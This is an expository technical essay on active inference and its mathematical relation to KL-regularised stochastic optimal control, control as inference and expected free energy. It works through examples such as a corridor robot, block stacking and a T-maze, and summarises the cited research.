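# Active inference as a control framework: its relation to KL-regularised control and its assumptions about the agent's model

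## What are the agents and the control problems being compared?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston at University College London. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which includes its goals as prior beliefs about what it will encounter. It perceives, plans and acts by minimising free energy, a score that is high when its beliefs fit badly with its model and its observations. Stochastic optimal control is an older engineering discipline for the same job. It looks for actions that keep expected cost low in a system with random disturbances. One branch of it, KL control, penalises the controller for every departure from what the system would have done on its own. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,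 which active inference also uses.

Active inference and KL control have similar formulas, which sometimes coincide. According to *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), minimising the free energy of a model with goals built into it is KL control, and active inference adds a few extra terms.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor four squares long, with its charging dock on the third square. The corridor comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which uses it to explain decision-making under uncertainty; the vacuum cleaner and dock are added here. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and its two *actions* are east and west. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. In this example,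 a move works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end wall stays where it is. Every step the robot takes before it docks has a *cost* of one unit (the paper counts rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed). The *horizon* is the number of steps over which costs count. If it is infinite, a discount factor below one usually shrinks later costs so that the total stays finite.

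If the robot always knows its square, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a cost or reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Choosing the cheapest action now is not enough, because an action also decides where the robot will have to start from next. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes the standard way round this, which is to compute for each state a *cost-to-go* v(s): the expected total cost of starting there and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

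v(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) },

where c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over all next states. In the corridor the costs-to-go come out at 2.35, 1.23, 0 and 1.11 for squares one to four. Square 4 is slightly better than square 2, although both lie next to the dock, because a failed move from square 4 leaves the robot against the wall and a failed move from square 2 carries it off to square 1.

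Most robots do not know exactly where they are. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an *observation*, whose probability depends on the hidden state. Let the robot sense the dock when it is on it, and let the other three squares look identical. It then has to work from a *belief*, a probability distribution over states. To update a belief b after an action a and an observation o, Kaelbling and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

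b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum over all previous states is the prediction of where the action has taken the robot. The factor in front weights the prediction for each state by how well that state explains the observation. Suppose the robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three squares without a dock. It moves east and senses no dock, and its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still senses no dock, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot has probably been pushing against the end wall all along.

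A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so one can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed MDP. But even four squares give a continuum of possible beliefs, which is why exact solutions of POMDPs are so hard to compute. The formulation also does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since every action does some of both. An optimal controller will take a detour to read a sign exactly when doing so lowers its expected cost. This matters for any comparison with active inference, which has a separate term for information.

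### Plans and policies

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state or belief to an action, or to a distribution over actions. Suppose the robot starts on square 2 or square 4 with equal probability and has one move. The plan "east" reaches the dock with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and "west" does no better. If the robot can read the number of its square just before it moves, the policy "east from 2, west from 4" reaches the dock with probability 0.9, but a plan fixed beforehand cannot use the reading. An agent that replans after every observation recovers part of this advantage, though it still scores each plan as if later observations could not change its actions.

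Much of the active inference literature calls a plan a "policy". *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) and *Scaling active inference* (2019) both define policies as sequences of actions. Kaelbling and colleagues instead used "plan" for a mapping from situations to actions, because fixed sequences "may only rarely execute as expected". In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) built an active inference agent around a policy in the control engineer's sense, and noted that it does not follow a fixed action sequence. A theorem about action sequences does not necessarily hold for mappings from situations to actions, or the reverse, even when both are called policies.

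### Entropy and divergence

The mathematics on both sides uses three quantities. The first is the *surprise* (or surprisal) of an event, −ln p, which is zero for a certain event and grows as the event becomes less likely. The *entropy* of a distribution is its average surprise, H(p) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s). It is zero when all the probability is on one state and reaches its maximum, ln K for K states, when all states are equally likely. For two states, the entropy is 0.69 when their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

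The *KL divergence* of q from p is the expected log ratio of the two, with the expectation under q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ].

The KL divergence of q from p is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not a distance, because the order matters. It is 0.37 when q is (0.9, 0.1) and p is (0.5, 0.5), but 0.51 when the two are swapped. It is infinite if q gives any probability to a state that p rules out. A controller penalised for its KL divergence from p can therefore never do anything that has zero probability under p. Similarly, if an agent's goals give an outcome zero probability, that outcome carries an infinite penalty, perhaps without the designer intending it.

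### Variational free energy

An active inference agent's *generative model* is its joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and actions. Leave actions aside for a moment and write it p(s, o). After an observation o, the agent would like to know the posterior p(s | o), and for that it needs p(o), the total probability of what it observed. Computing p(o) means summing over every possible state of the world, which is out of the question for a large model. So the agent works with an approximate belief q(s) and a quantity that it can compute. Millidge and colleagues derive it by multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum:

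−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(s) [ p(s, o) / q(s) ]

≤ −Σ q(s) ln [ p(s, o) / q(s) ]

= Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s, o) ] = F.

The second line uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. F, the *variational free energy*, is therefore an upper bound on surprise. The gap between them is the KL term in F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)). Since −ln p(o) does not depend on q, changing q can lower F only by bringing q closer to the true posterior.

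Splitting the joint distribution the other way, into a prior p(s) and a likelihood p(o | s), gives the form that people compute in practice:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s).

The first term is *complexity*, the distance the belief has moved from the prior. The sum in the second term is *accuracy*, the expected log probability of the observation under the belief, so that free energy is complexity minus accuracy. (Some authors, among them Millidge and colleagues, attach the label "accuracy" to the term with its minus sign, where smaller is better.)

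A two-state example shows the trade-off. The robot must infer only whether it is at the dock or elsewhere, and its prior probability of being at the dock is 0.25. Its sensor is now unreliable, and a light comes on with probability 0.9 at the dock and 0.1 elsewhere. When the light comes on, the surprise is −ln 0.30 = 1.20, because the total probability of that observation was 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the dock to 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. Three candidate beliefs compare as follows.

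| Belief that the robot is at the dock | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (keep the prior) | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 (Bayes' rule) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 1 (jump to certainty) | 1.39 | 0.11 | 1.49 |

Keeping the prior adds no complexity but explains the light badly. Certainty explains the light best, but the added complexity outweighs the better fit. The Bayesian belief has the lowest free energy, and there the bound is tight, meaning that F equals the surprise. In larger models, designers restrict q to a manageable family, most often one that treats groups of variables as independent, and the minimum of F then usually stays above the surprise.

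The agent perceives by changing q for a given observation. It can also lower its free energy by acting, because actions change what it will observe next. If the model predicts that the robot will be at the dock, the robot can make its observations agree with the model by going there. But the agent has to choose its actions before it can see their results. Since 2015, active inference agents have usually ranked their plans by an *expected free energy*, which combines the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes with a term for uncertainty. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes a POMDP as the usual generative model, with variational free energy used for beliefs and expected free energy used for the prior probability of each plan.

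### Where the two traditions come from

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces the idea of perception as unconscious inference to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators later noticed that approximate Bayesian inference in machine learning optimises a quantity formally identical to the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics. Friston adopted this quantity for the *free energy principle*, which holds that organisms persist by staying within a limited range of states and so keeping their surprise low. Kenny argues that active inference can be formulated without the free energy principle, a point on which researchers disagree.

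The early account of action did not include planning. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) describes action in continuous time as gradient descent on the free energy of the present moment. One of its simulated agents had a model in which it moved along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic trajectory. The environment had no such dynamics, and without action the agent's state would have decayed to zero. The agent still moved along the attractor because every deviation produced a prediction error, which action cancelled. The generative model did not represent action; it produced predictions that action fulfilled. The same scheme solved the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a weak car has to back away from a hill before it can climb it.

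Friston and colleagues concluded that adaptive behaviour needs no notion of reward, value or utility. Their proof of concept doesn't support a claim that strong, because someone had to specify the agent's distribution of desired states, and that distribution functions as a reward. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) were more conciliatory in *What is value*. They moved to discrete MDPs and POMDPs, cited Kappen's work on control as KL minimisation, and wrote that prior beliefs can absorb the cost functions of optimal control. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) introduced expected free energy in *Active inference and epistemic value*, and presented their scheme as a generalisation of both expected utility and KL control.

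The engineers instead wanted to reduce the computation needed. Bert Kappen's 2005 paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, replaces the Bellman equation with an average over random trajectories for a class of continuous problems with noise. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, finds a forerunner in Itami's work from 2001 and 2003, which borrowed its mathematics from quantum mechanics. Patil also notes that risk-sensitive control, which considers the spread of the total cost as well as its average, had been developing separately since the 1970s.

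Emanuel Todorov, at the University of Washington, reached related results for discrete states from 2006 on by letting the agent choose transition probabilities directly, with a KL penalty for changing them. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) then showed that, for this class of problems, finding the optimal control is the same computation as inference in a probabilistic model, with path integral control as a special case. By 2012, Todorov's university page listed a paper on dualities between relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) and free energy, terms Friston had been using to describe the brain.

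Milosevic and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise reward, has algorithms with proofs of convergence and of steady improvement, and that the corresponding properties of expected free energy are far less well understood. If the two traditions are mathematically equivalent, those proofs would also apply to active inference. The known faults would carry over too. For example, Nuijten and colleagues point out that in control by inference, an agent that conditions on reaching its goal tends to assume that chance events will turn out in its favour, and so favours plans that work only with luck. The equivalence breaks down at the extra terms of active inference. Proofs about KL control don't cover an agent that uses those terms, so the terms need to be justified by showing that they improve its behaviour.

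## How does KL control turn the choice of actions into inference?

In KL control the agent chooses the next-state probabilities u(s′ | s) directly, instead of picking an action from a list as in an ordinary MDP. It is penalised for moving them away from the *passive dynamics* p(s′ | s), the transition probabilities that hold when it exerts no control. For a robot in a corridor the passive dynamics might be a random walk. For a robot arm, they describe how the arm moves with its motors off. Todorov argues that a label like "go left" means nothing apart from the transition probabilities it stands for. Probabilities also vary continuously, so calculus can find the best ones, whereas finding the best label in a list requires search.

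One step from state s costs

c(s) + KL(u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s)),

where c(s) is any function that measures how undesirable the state is. The agent cannot jump straight to its goal or walk through a wall, since p rules those transitions out.

### The optimal distribution over trajectories

Kappen and colleagues apply this cost to whole trajectories. Write τ for the sequence of states that follows the starting state, u(τ) and p(τ) for its probability with and without control, and c(τ) for the state costs added up along it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The KL costs of the separate steps therefore add up to one divergence between distributions over trajectories, and the expected total cost is

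C(u) = KL(u(τ) ‖ p(τ)) + Σ u(τ) c(τ)

= Σ u(τ) ln [ u(τ) / ( p(τ) e^(−c(τ)) ) ].

The second line looks like a KL divergence from p(τ) e^(−c(τ)), except that this function does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ p(τ) e^(−c(τ)), makes it a proper distribution:

u*(τ) = p(τ) e^(−c(τ)) / Z,

C(u) = KL(u ‖ u*) − ln Z.

Only the divergence depends on u, and it is zero when u equals u*. Under optimal control, the probability of each trajectory is therefore its passive probability times the exponential of minus its cost, divided by the normalising constant Z. The optimal cost is −ln Z.

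Variational free energy splits in the same way, into complexity minus accuracy. In KL control, the divergence from the passive dynamics is the complexity, and the expected state cost is minus the accuracy. The passive dynamics are the prior, e^(−c) is the likelihood, Z is the probability of the observation and u* is the posterior. A KL controller therefore applies Bayes' rule to its own future, as though it had already observed a good outcome.

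In a one-step example with three possible next states, the passive probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the state costs are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each probability by e^(−cost) gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200, which add up to Z = 0.378. Dividing by Z gives controlled probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the optimal cost is −ln 0.378 = 0.97.

| Probabilities of the three states | Expected state cost | KL from passive dynamics | Total |
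|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (no control) | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 (optimal) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 1 (certain of the free state) | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Forcing the system into the best state has a higher cost than leaving it alone, because the passive dynamics reach that state only one time in five. The optimal behaviour is random even though nothing is hidden from the agent and no opponent is trying to guess its next move.

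### Backward messages instead of the Bellman equation

Z is a sum over every possible trajectory, but the passive dynamics are Markov and the costs add up step by step, so one can do the sum from the end backwards. Let z(s) be the part of the sum that starts from state s. At the final time z(s) = e^(−c(s)), and before that

z_t(s) = e^(−c(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z_(t+1)(s′).

Todorov calls z the *desirability* of a state. The optimal cost-to-go is v(s) = −ln z(s), and the optimal transition probabilities are proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′). Apart from where the current state's cost is counted, the values of z are the backward messages that an inference algorithm passes along a chain of variables to compute what later observations imply about earlier states.

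This equation has a weighted sum where the Bellman equation has a minimum over actions, so it is linear in z, and problems of this kind are called *linearly solvable MDPs*. In the corridor, let the passive dynamics send the robot east or west with equal probability, and keep the cost of one per step until it docks. With a fixed goal and no time limit, z no longer depends on t. It is 1 at the dock, and for square 4 the equation is z = e^(−1) (½ z + ½), which gives 0.23. Solving for the other two squares as well gives costs-to-go of 3.14, 1.65, 0 and 1.49 for squares 1 to 4. These are higher than in the ordinary MDP because steering now adds to the cost. The optimal probability of moving to the dock is 0.96 from square 2 and 0.82 from square 4.

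According to Todorov, solving such a problem takes about half the computation of one round of policy iteration, a standard algorithm that normally needs several rounds. On a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, his method found shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming. On a car-on-a-hill task, it was ten times faster than policy iteration and a hundred times faster than value iteration, the other standard method. The method also favours error-tolerant behaviour, because the cost-to-go is lower where several routes lead to the goal and the agent can stay close to its passive dynamics. A common formulation that discounts future costs does not benefit, because discounting makes the equation nonlinear again.

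Todorov had found the KL divergence in the Bellman equation, between one time step and the next, and Kappen and colleagues then found it in the total cost. This matters in practice because, if the optimal control is a posterior distribution, any algorithm for approximating posteriors is also an algorithm for control, including those that don't use a cost-to-go.

### Stacking blocks by inference

Kappen and colleagues tried this on a version of the block-stacking puzzle from early AI research. Blocks stand in piles at locations around a ring. At each step the controller may move one block to a neighbouring location. Under the passive dynamics, the block's location and the direction of the move are both uniformly random. The experimenters set a goal by conditioning on the final arrangement, as they would on an observation.

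For four blocks and four locations, they could compute the exact answer. The task was to move a tower from location 1 to location 3, on the opposite side of the ring, in eight steps. The optimal control moved the first block left or right with equal probability, because the ring is symmetric. The controller took the most probable action at each step. It spread the blocks out until there was one at every location, then rebuilt the tower at the goal.

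They used the junction tree algorithm for this, which groups variables into clusters until the graph of clusters has no loops. Its memory use rises steeply with cluster size, and four blocks on six locations with a horizon of 11 already took about 15 gigabytes. For larger puzzles they used two approximations. *Belief propagation* passes messages between neighbouring variables as if the graph had no loops. It converged quickly and found a correct plan every time with four locations, but failed to converge with more, almost regardless of the number of blocks. The *cluster variation method* approximates the joint distribution by many small overlapping ones. It found a correct plan in all 50 runs for each puzzle size, but needed more computing time.

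Replacing the goal with a penalty for disorder made the task harder. The controller then also had to choose where to build a tower, so many more arrangements remained plausible late in the plan. Belief propagation gave no usable solution. The cluster variation method handled 40 blocks on eight locations over 80 steps, using 27 megabytes of memory and about an hour per time step. A plain table for the same problem would need 6.5 trillion entries. The solution looked right, but computing an exact one for comparison was infeasible. Hard problems remain hard when control is turned into inference, but a different set of approximations becomes available, and these break down at different points from those of dynamic programming.

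### Continuous time and its price

Many physical systems move continuously, and for these the theory becomes *path integral control*. Suppose that the state x changes according to

dx = f(x) dt + B(x) (a dt + σ dω),

where f is the drift without control, a is the action (a vector of forces, say), ω is Brownian motion, σ is the strength of the noise, and the matrix B determines which directions the forces can push in. Over a short time h the passive system ends up in a Gaussian cloud, and control shifts the centre of the cloud without changing its shape. In one dimension with B = 1 the shift is ha and the variance is hσ². The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, so it equals h a² / 2σ². Added up over time, the control cost becomes a quadratic energy cost, which engineers had been using all along for other reasons. The cost-to-go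 is

v(x) = −ln E[ e^(−total state cost) ],

with the expectation over random paths of the uncontrolled system. One can estimate it by letting simulated paths drift from x and averaging.

The formula holds only under two conditions, both visible in the equation of motion. The first is that noise and control enter through the same channels, since B multiplies both. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) explain in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that whatever the controller can do could also happen by chance, and whatever can happen by chance the controller could also do. This excludes a boat whose engine pushes it only forwards while waves also push it sideways. Todorov considers this condition the more serious limitation, because it rules out disturbances that the actuators cannot counteract.

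The second condition is that the control cost depends on the noise. Since the cost is a²/2σ², doubling σ cuts the cost of the same push to a quarter, and when there is hardly any noise, every push has a very high cost. Fuel use doesn't normally depend on noise in this way. The designer can compensate by scaling up the state costs, but only until e^(−c) becomes too small for a computer to represent. One scale factor also cannot set the control costs of several motors separately, so the noisiest motor always has the lowest cost for the same push.

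Layeghi, Tonneau and Mistry (2021), in *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization*, compared the sampling form on simulated robots with a standard solver that follows derivatives of the cost. On balancing a pole on a cart, where the cost is smooth, the derivative solver reached less than a third of the sampling controller's cost in a fifth of the time. When the robot had to spin an object with a finger or push a ball, contact made the derivatives useless, and the derivative solver failed on every attempt. The sampling controller always succeeded on these two tasks, though pushing the ball took 74 seconds of computation. On reaching past obstacles, it succeeded only a quarter of the time. A hybrid that adds a second KL term, pulling the samples towards the derivative solver's answer, gave the best results and completed all four tasks every time.

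### Can the agent carry out the solution?

KL control finds the best transition probabilities, but a robot may have no motor setting that produces them. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) raise this objection in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*. In the corridor example, the KL solution reaches the dock from square 2 with probability 0.96, which the robot can't achieve because its moves work only nine times in ten. From square 4, the solution moves west with probability 0.82, which the robot can achieve by choosing west most of the time and east occasionally.

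Rawlik and colleagues show that even the simplest continuous problem has this defect when time comes in steps. For example, a system may start at x = 2. An action a moves it to 2 + a plus noise with variance 1, and the cost is half the squared final position plus half the squared action. Multiplying the passive Gaussian by e^(−cost) gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½, at an apparent cost of 1.35. But an action can only move the mean. The variance stays at 1, and randomising the action would increase it. The best available action is a = −1, which gives mean 1, variance 1 and a cost of 1.50. The KL solution still gives the right action here but underestimates the cost. Over several steps, with less convenient cost functions, underestimating the cost-to-go in some places can lead to wrong actions.

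The defect disappears as the time step shrinks. Dvijotham and Todorov note that a discrete KL controller may reshape the Gaussian in ways the physical control cannot, but this extra freedom does not change the optimal control law in the limit. The objection therefore applies in full to coarse time steps and to discrete problems like the corridor, but not to path integral control in continuous time.

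Todorov approximates a discrete MDP with a KL-control problem. He chooses the passive dynamics and state costs so that each action of the original MDP keeps its cost in the KL version, solves that version, and then takes the available action nearest to the solution. On a machine-maintenance problem with 100 states and ten actions, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than optimal, while a random policy was 64% worse. He had no general bound on the error. Rawlik and colleagues add that the method is not useful for problems with continuous states or actions.

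### The general form

The alternative is to leave the world's transition probabilities alone and to charge the agent only for its choice of actions. The agent then has a policy π(a | s) and a *reference policy* π₀(a | s), and maximises

E[ Σ { r(s, a) − λ KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)) } ],

where r is the reward, or minus the cost, and λ is a *temperature* that sets the price of departing from the reference. The inverse temperature 1/λ multiplies the reward wherever it appears in an exponent. The solution satisfies the *soft Bellman equation*:

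Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = λ ln Σ π₀(a | s) e^(Q(s, a)/λ),

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Q is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, and V is the value of the state. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It is close to that maximum when the temperature λ is low, and close to the average under the reference policy when λ is high. If the three states of the earlier example are treated as actions with rewards −2, −1 and 0, the third has a reference probability of 0.2. Its optimal probability is 0.97 at λ = 0.25, 0.53 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 4.

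If each action leads to one certain next state, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, and the general form reduces to KL control. With random transitions, the two forms differ. The soft Bellman equation then takes a log-sum-exp over actions but an ordinary average of V over next states, so it is no longer linear in e^V and must be solved iteratively. However, the resulting policy is always one the agent can carry out. The general form can also include discounting, which is equivalent to a fixed probability that the process stops at each step.

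Temperature can change what kind of plan is optimal. Kappen and colleagues simulated hunters on a grid who could each catch a hare alone or, in pairs, a stag worth five times as much, with a random walk as the passive dynamics. At temperature λ = 10 the hunters went for the hares, because coordinating would have taken them too far from the random walk. At λ = 0.1 they paired up for the stags. Belief propagation found both kinds of plan with ten hunters on 400 squares, where the joint state has about 10²⁶ possible values. In large games the approximate cost changed abruptly near λ = 1, as in a phase transition. The cooperative plan was also harder to compute, because belief propagation needed more iterations at lower temperatures and sometimes failed to converge at very low ones.

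With a uniform reference policy, the KL divergence is a constant minus the policy's entropy. The agent then maximises reward plus λ times entropy, which is called *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*. Any other reference policy π₀ can be included in the reward r by adding λ ln π₀(a | s) to it. The KL-regularised objective is also common in training language models, where the reference policy is the model before that training.

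One can recover the ordinary optimum by lowering the temperature, or by keeping it fixed and changing the reference. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) start from an initial reference, solve the problem, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that the expected cost of the policies converges to the optimal cost, provided that the first reference gives every action some probability. In the three-action example, the probability of the best action rises from 0.2 to 0.53, 0.80 and 0.93 in three rounds. They also show that each round is easy because the policies can be random. If one allows only deterministic policies and uses a uniform reference, the penalty is the same for every policy, so minimising the divergence is exactly the original control problem.

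### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the soft Bellman equation from the other end, starting from a probabilistic model. To the states and actions he adds a binary *optimality variable* O at each time step, with

p(O = 1 | s, a) = e^(r(s, a)/λ).

A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the optimal policy. The agent then assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers which actions it probably took, an approach called *control as inference*. Nothing in the environment produces O, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) treats it as a device for writing any cost function as a log-likelihood. For a quadratic cost, O is unnecessary because the goal can be treated as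 a measurement with Gaussian noise. Finding the control is then the same calculation as reconstructing a past trajectory from noisy measurements.

The posterior probability of a trajectory is proportional to its prior probability times exp(total reward/λ). This is the KL control formula, with the reference policy and the world's transition probabilities together forming the passive dynamics. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the backward messages of exact inference satisfy the soft Bellman equation in exponential form. If outcomes are random, exact inference also revises the transition probabilities to favour high-reward outcomes, so the resulting policy relies on luck. This revision is justified only if the KL controller can actually change those probabilities.

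Levine's remedy is to restrict the inference. He approximates the posterior by a distribution in which only the policy may vary and the transition probabilities stay as they are. The bound on the log probability of success, which is minus a variational free energy, then becomes

ln p(all O = 1) ≥ E[ Σ { r(s, a)/λ − ln ( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) } ],

and maximising the right-hand side gives back the general form. Levine admits that the fix is less satisfying than plain inference in a graphical model, and with reason. Probability theory does not require the restriction. The designer adds it, because the designer knows that wishing does not change the odds. KL-regularised control is thus approximate inference, and its policy is better than the exact posterior's precisely because of what the approximation leaves out.

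Control as inference normally yields a policy, but Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) rework it for plans in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. This removes the divergence between action distributions at each step and replaces the reference policy with a prior over whole plans. The probability of a plan is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its negative accumulated cost. They also point out that control as inference explores only at random, through the entropy of its policy.

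That matters most when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that Levine's version has a shortcoming here. The optimality variable depends only on reward, and entropy rewards an action for being unpredictable, whether or not the agent would learn anything from it. Such an agent will sometimes try an unfamiliar door, but no more often than one it has opened a hundred times if both look equally rewarding.

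## How does an active inference agent choose what to do?

An active inference agent ranks plans by their expected free energy, a score that counts what the agent expects to learn as well as what it expects to get. It would therefore try unfamiliar options more often than an agent that counts only what it expects to get.

### One cycle of planning

The clearest account of the procedure comes from van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*. At each time step the agent first updates its belief about the present state by Bayes' rule, as the robot in the corridor did. It then takes each plan in turn and rolls the belief forward through its generative model. Write α for a plan (most of the literature writes π, which here stands for a policy). The predicted states q(s_τ | α) at a future time τ come from repeating the prediction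 step of the belief update, with the plan supplying the actions. The predicted observations are

q(o_τ | α) = Σ p(o_τ | s_τ) q(s_τ | α).

From these predictions the agent computes an expected free energy for each future step, and adds the steps up to get the plan's score G(α). Lower is better. The scores then become probabilities:

q(α) = E(α) e^(−G(α)) / Σ E(α′) e^(−G(α′)).

E is the *plan prior*, which represents the agent's habits. If it is uniform, the formula is a softmax of the negative scores, and a plan that scores one unit lower than another is 2.7 times as probable. The agent performs one action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again with the next observation. The formula has the same form as the KL controller's optimal distribution, with plans in place of trajectories, the plan prior in place of the passive dynamics and expected free energy in place of cost.

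Some versions, including Kenny's, give each plan the weight E(α) e^(−F(α)−G(α)), where F(α) is the variational free energy of the past observations under that plan. The extra factor treats the agent's own past actions as unknown, and favours plans that would explain what it has observed. As van Oostrum and colleagues show, it affects the next action only if the habits tie future actions to past ones. (Their appendix prints all three terms with the wrong sign.)

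An agent can use several rules to get from plan probabilities to an action. In the basic scheme, it samples a plan and takes that plan's first action. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, instead add up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and choose the action with the largest total. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) mentions a third option, which is to take the first action of the most probable plan. These rules can lead to different actions. For example, if one plan that starts east has probability 0.4 and three plans that start west have probability 0.2 each, the most probable plan starts east, but west has the larger total.

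With four actions and ten steps, there are over a million plans. Da Costa and colleagues suggest dropping a plan as soon as its score becomes much worse than the best so far, but concede that this does not help enough at long horizons. The game-playing agent described in *AXIOM* (2025) uses a method from path integral control. It samples some plans, keeps those with the lowest expected free energy, and uses them to shift its sampling towards better actions.

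### What the score contains

The agent's goals enter through a *preference prior* C(o), a probability distribution over observations that gives preferred ones a high probability. A designer who starts from a reward r can set C proportional to e^(βr), where β is the inverse temperature. For a single future step, the expected free energy is

G(α) = KL(q(o | α) ‖ C(o)) + Σ q(s | α) H(p(o | s)).

The first term is the *risk*, which measures how far the predicted distribution of observations diverges from the preferred one. The second is the *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the observation once the state is known. A plan that leads into a dark room has high ambiguity if the agent's camera returns noise there.

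The second common form follows in two steps. Writing out the KL divergence gives

G(α) = −Σ q(o | α) ln C(o) − [ H(q(o | α)) − Σ q(s | α) H(p(o | s)) ].

The sum before the bracket is the expected log preference, which the literature also calls pragmatic or extrinsic value. The bracket is the agent's uncertainty about the coming observation, minus the part that would remain if it knew the state. By Bayes' rule, q(s | o, α) / q(s | α) = p(o | s) / q(o | α), so one can read the same quantity the other way round, as what the observation is expected to reveal about the state:

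G(α) = −Σ q(o | α) ln C(o) − Σ q(o | α) KL(q(s | o, α) ‖ q(s | α)).

The last sum is the *information gain*. The agent therefore minimises risk plus ambiguity, or equivalently maximises expected log preference plus information gain. The two forms are equal if the predicted observations come from the agent's own likelihood p(o | s) and q(s | o, α) is the exact posterior under its predictions. They can differ if the posterior is approximate. Neither form restricts the preferences over observations.

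If the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, a further term measures the expected information gain about them. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* calls this term *novelty*. It gives a robot with a new sensor a reason to use the sensor just to find out how reliable it is.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) acknowledges that it is not entirely correct to describe expected free energy as the average variational free energy of future observations, although the name suggests this and the description is common. Researchers also dispute whether the score follows from minimising free energy at all.

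### A maze with a cue

Van Oostrum and colleagues use a T-shaped maze, a standard test in the active inference literature, as their worked example. The agent starts in the centre. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, with either arrangement equally likely, and a cue at a fourth location shows which arm holds the reward. The agent's log preferences are 3 for a reward, 2 for neither and 1 for a loss. It makes two moves, so it has 16 possible plans.

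As far as the agent knows at the start, an arm is as likely to bring the loss as the reward. Its expected log preference is therefore 2, the same as everywhere else, and only information separates the plans. A step at the cue is worth ln 2 = 0.69. A step in an arm is worth 0.60, because what the agent finds there nearly always reveals the arrangement, and a step in the centre is worth nothing. Adding up the published plan probabilities by first move gives 0.30 for the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying put. An agent that samples its plan will thus run into an arm without looking more than half the time, whereas one that takes the action with the largest total always goes to the cue first. (In the maze as the paper describes it, an agent that enters an arm has to stay there, but the published probabilities fit an agent that can leave. Closing the arms brings the cue and each arm almost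 level, at 0.287 and 0.285.)

The most probable single plan, with probability 0.091, is to visit the cue twice, although the second visit would teach the agent nothing. This happens because the agent uses the common shortcut of scoring each future step separately, so its prediction for the second step ignores what it would have learned at the first. Scoring the whole sequence jointly would count the information only once.

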